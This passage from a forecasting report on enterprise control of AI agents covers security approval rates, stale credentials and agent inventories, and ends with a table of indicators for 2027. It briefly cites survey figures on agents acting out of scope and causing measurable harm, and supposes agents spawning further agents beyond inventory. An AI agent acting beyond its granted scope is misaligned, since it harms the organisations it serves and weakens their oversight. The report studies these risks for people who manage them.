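A severe incident could restore central approval. If an unreviewed agent shut down a payment network for three days, the skipped review would clearly be the cause, which was never clear in the large cloud breaches. The chance that security chiefs approve agents at more than 30% of organisations might then rise from 15% to 40%. It would stay below half because the Target breach brought security teams money and attention but no veto, and because companies might drop the new approvals once the wait got too long.

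The forecast about old permissions would be too pessimistic for agents if suppliers shipped strong defaults early. If a platform cancelled any permission that an agent had not used for 90 days, most abandoned agents would lose their access within months. At a removal rate of 6% a year, removing half of those permissions would take 11 years. Datadog's figures show that old keys don't become more common on every platform. In Microsoft's cloud, the share of applications with a key more than three years old fell from about 17% in 2024 to 13% in 2026. The share for comparable accounts rose to about 30% in Amazon's cloud and 29% in Google's, and Datadog doesn't explain why the trends differ.

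Agents could also spread faster than companies can inventory them. On Amazon's cloud, the share of organisations using hosted AI services rose from 13% to 21% between September 2025 and September 2026. In the Cequence survey, nearly 40% of organisations already ran more than 20 agents. If agents start creating other agents faster than companies retire them, the share of security executives who can identify all their companies' agents may fall. Okta put that share at 47%, and a drop like the one for connected devices would take it to 33% in two years, well below the likely range. Breaches through agents' credentials would then probably exceed 5% as well.

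### Signs to check by the end of 2027

In the February 2026 Arkose survey, 97% of leaders expected a material security or fraud incident driven by an AI agent within 12 months, so their prediction can soon be checked. In the Cequence survey, only 29% of organisations had suffered measurable harm from an agent acting out of scope. Arkose's question also covers attacks by other people's agents, so the share of organisations that have such an incident should be higher than 29%, but a share near 97% would be very surprising.

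A small change in most of the other signs means little. With about 300 respondents a year, Okta's figure could move eight points by chance alone, and the Cequence figure could move seven. The thresholds for those two surveys allow for this.

| When | What to check | Sign of more control | Sign of less control |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | Keys found in 2025 that still work (now 77%, about 70% expected) | Below 65% | Above 75% |
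| May 2027 | Breaches through agents' credentials, if Verizon reports them | Below 2% | Above 8% |
| June 2027 | Security executives confident they can identify all agents (now 47%) | 55% or more | 39% or less |
| August 2027 | Organisations where security chiefs approve agents (now 16%) | 23% or more | 9% or less |
| November 2027 | Organisations that keep the default long-lived keys in Microsoft's AI services (now 97%) | Below 80% | Still about 97% |

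The last of these may be the most useful, because it depends mainly on a single decision by Microsoft. If Microsoft stops generating the keys automatically, anyone can read about it in the documentation the same day. Datadog's figure would take longer to fall, because existing keys would keep working until someone switched them off.
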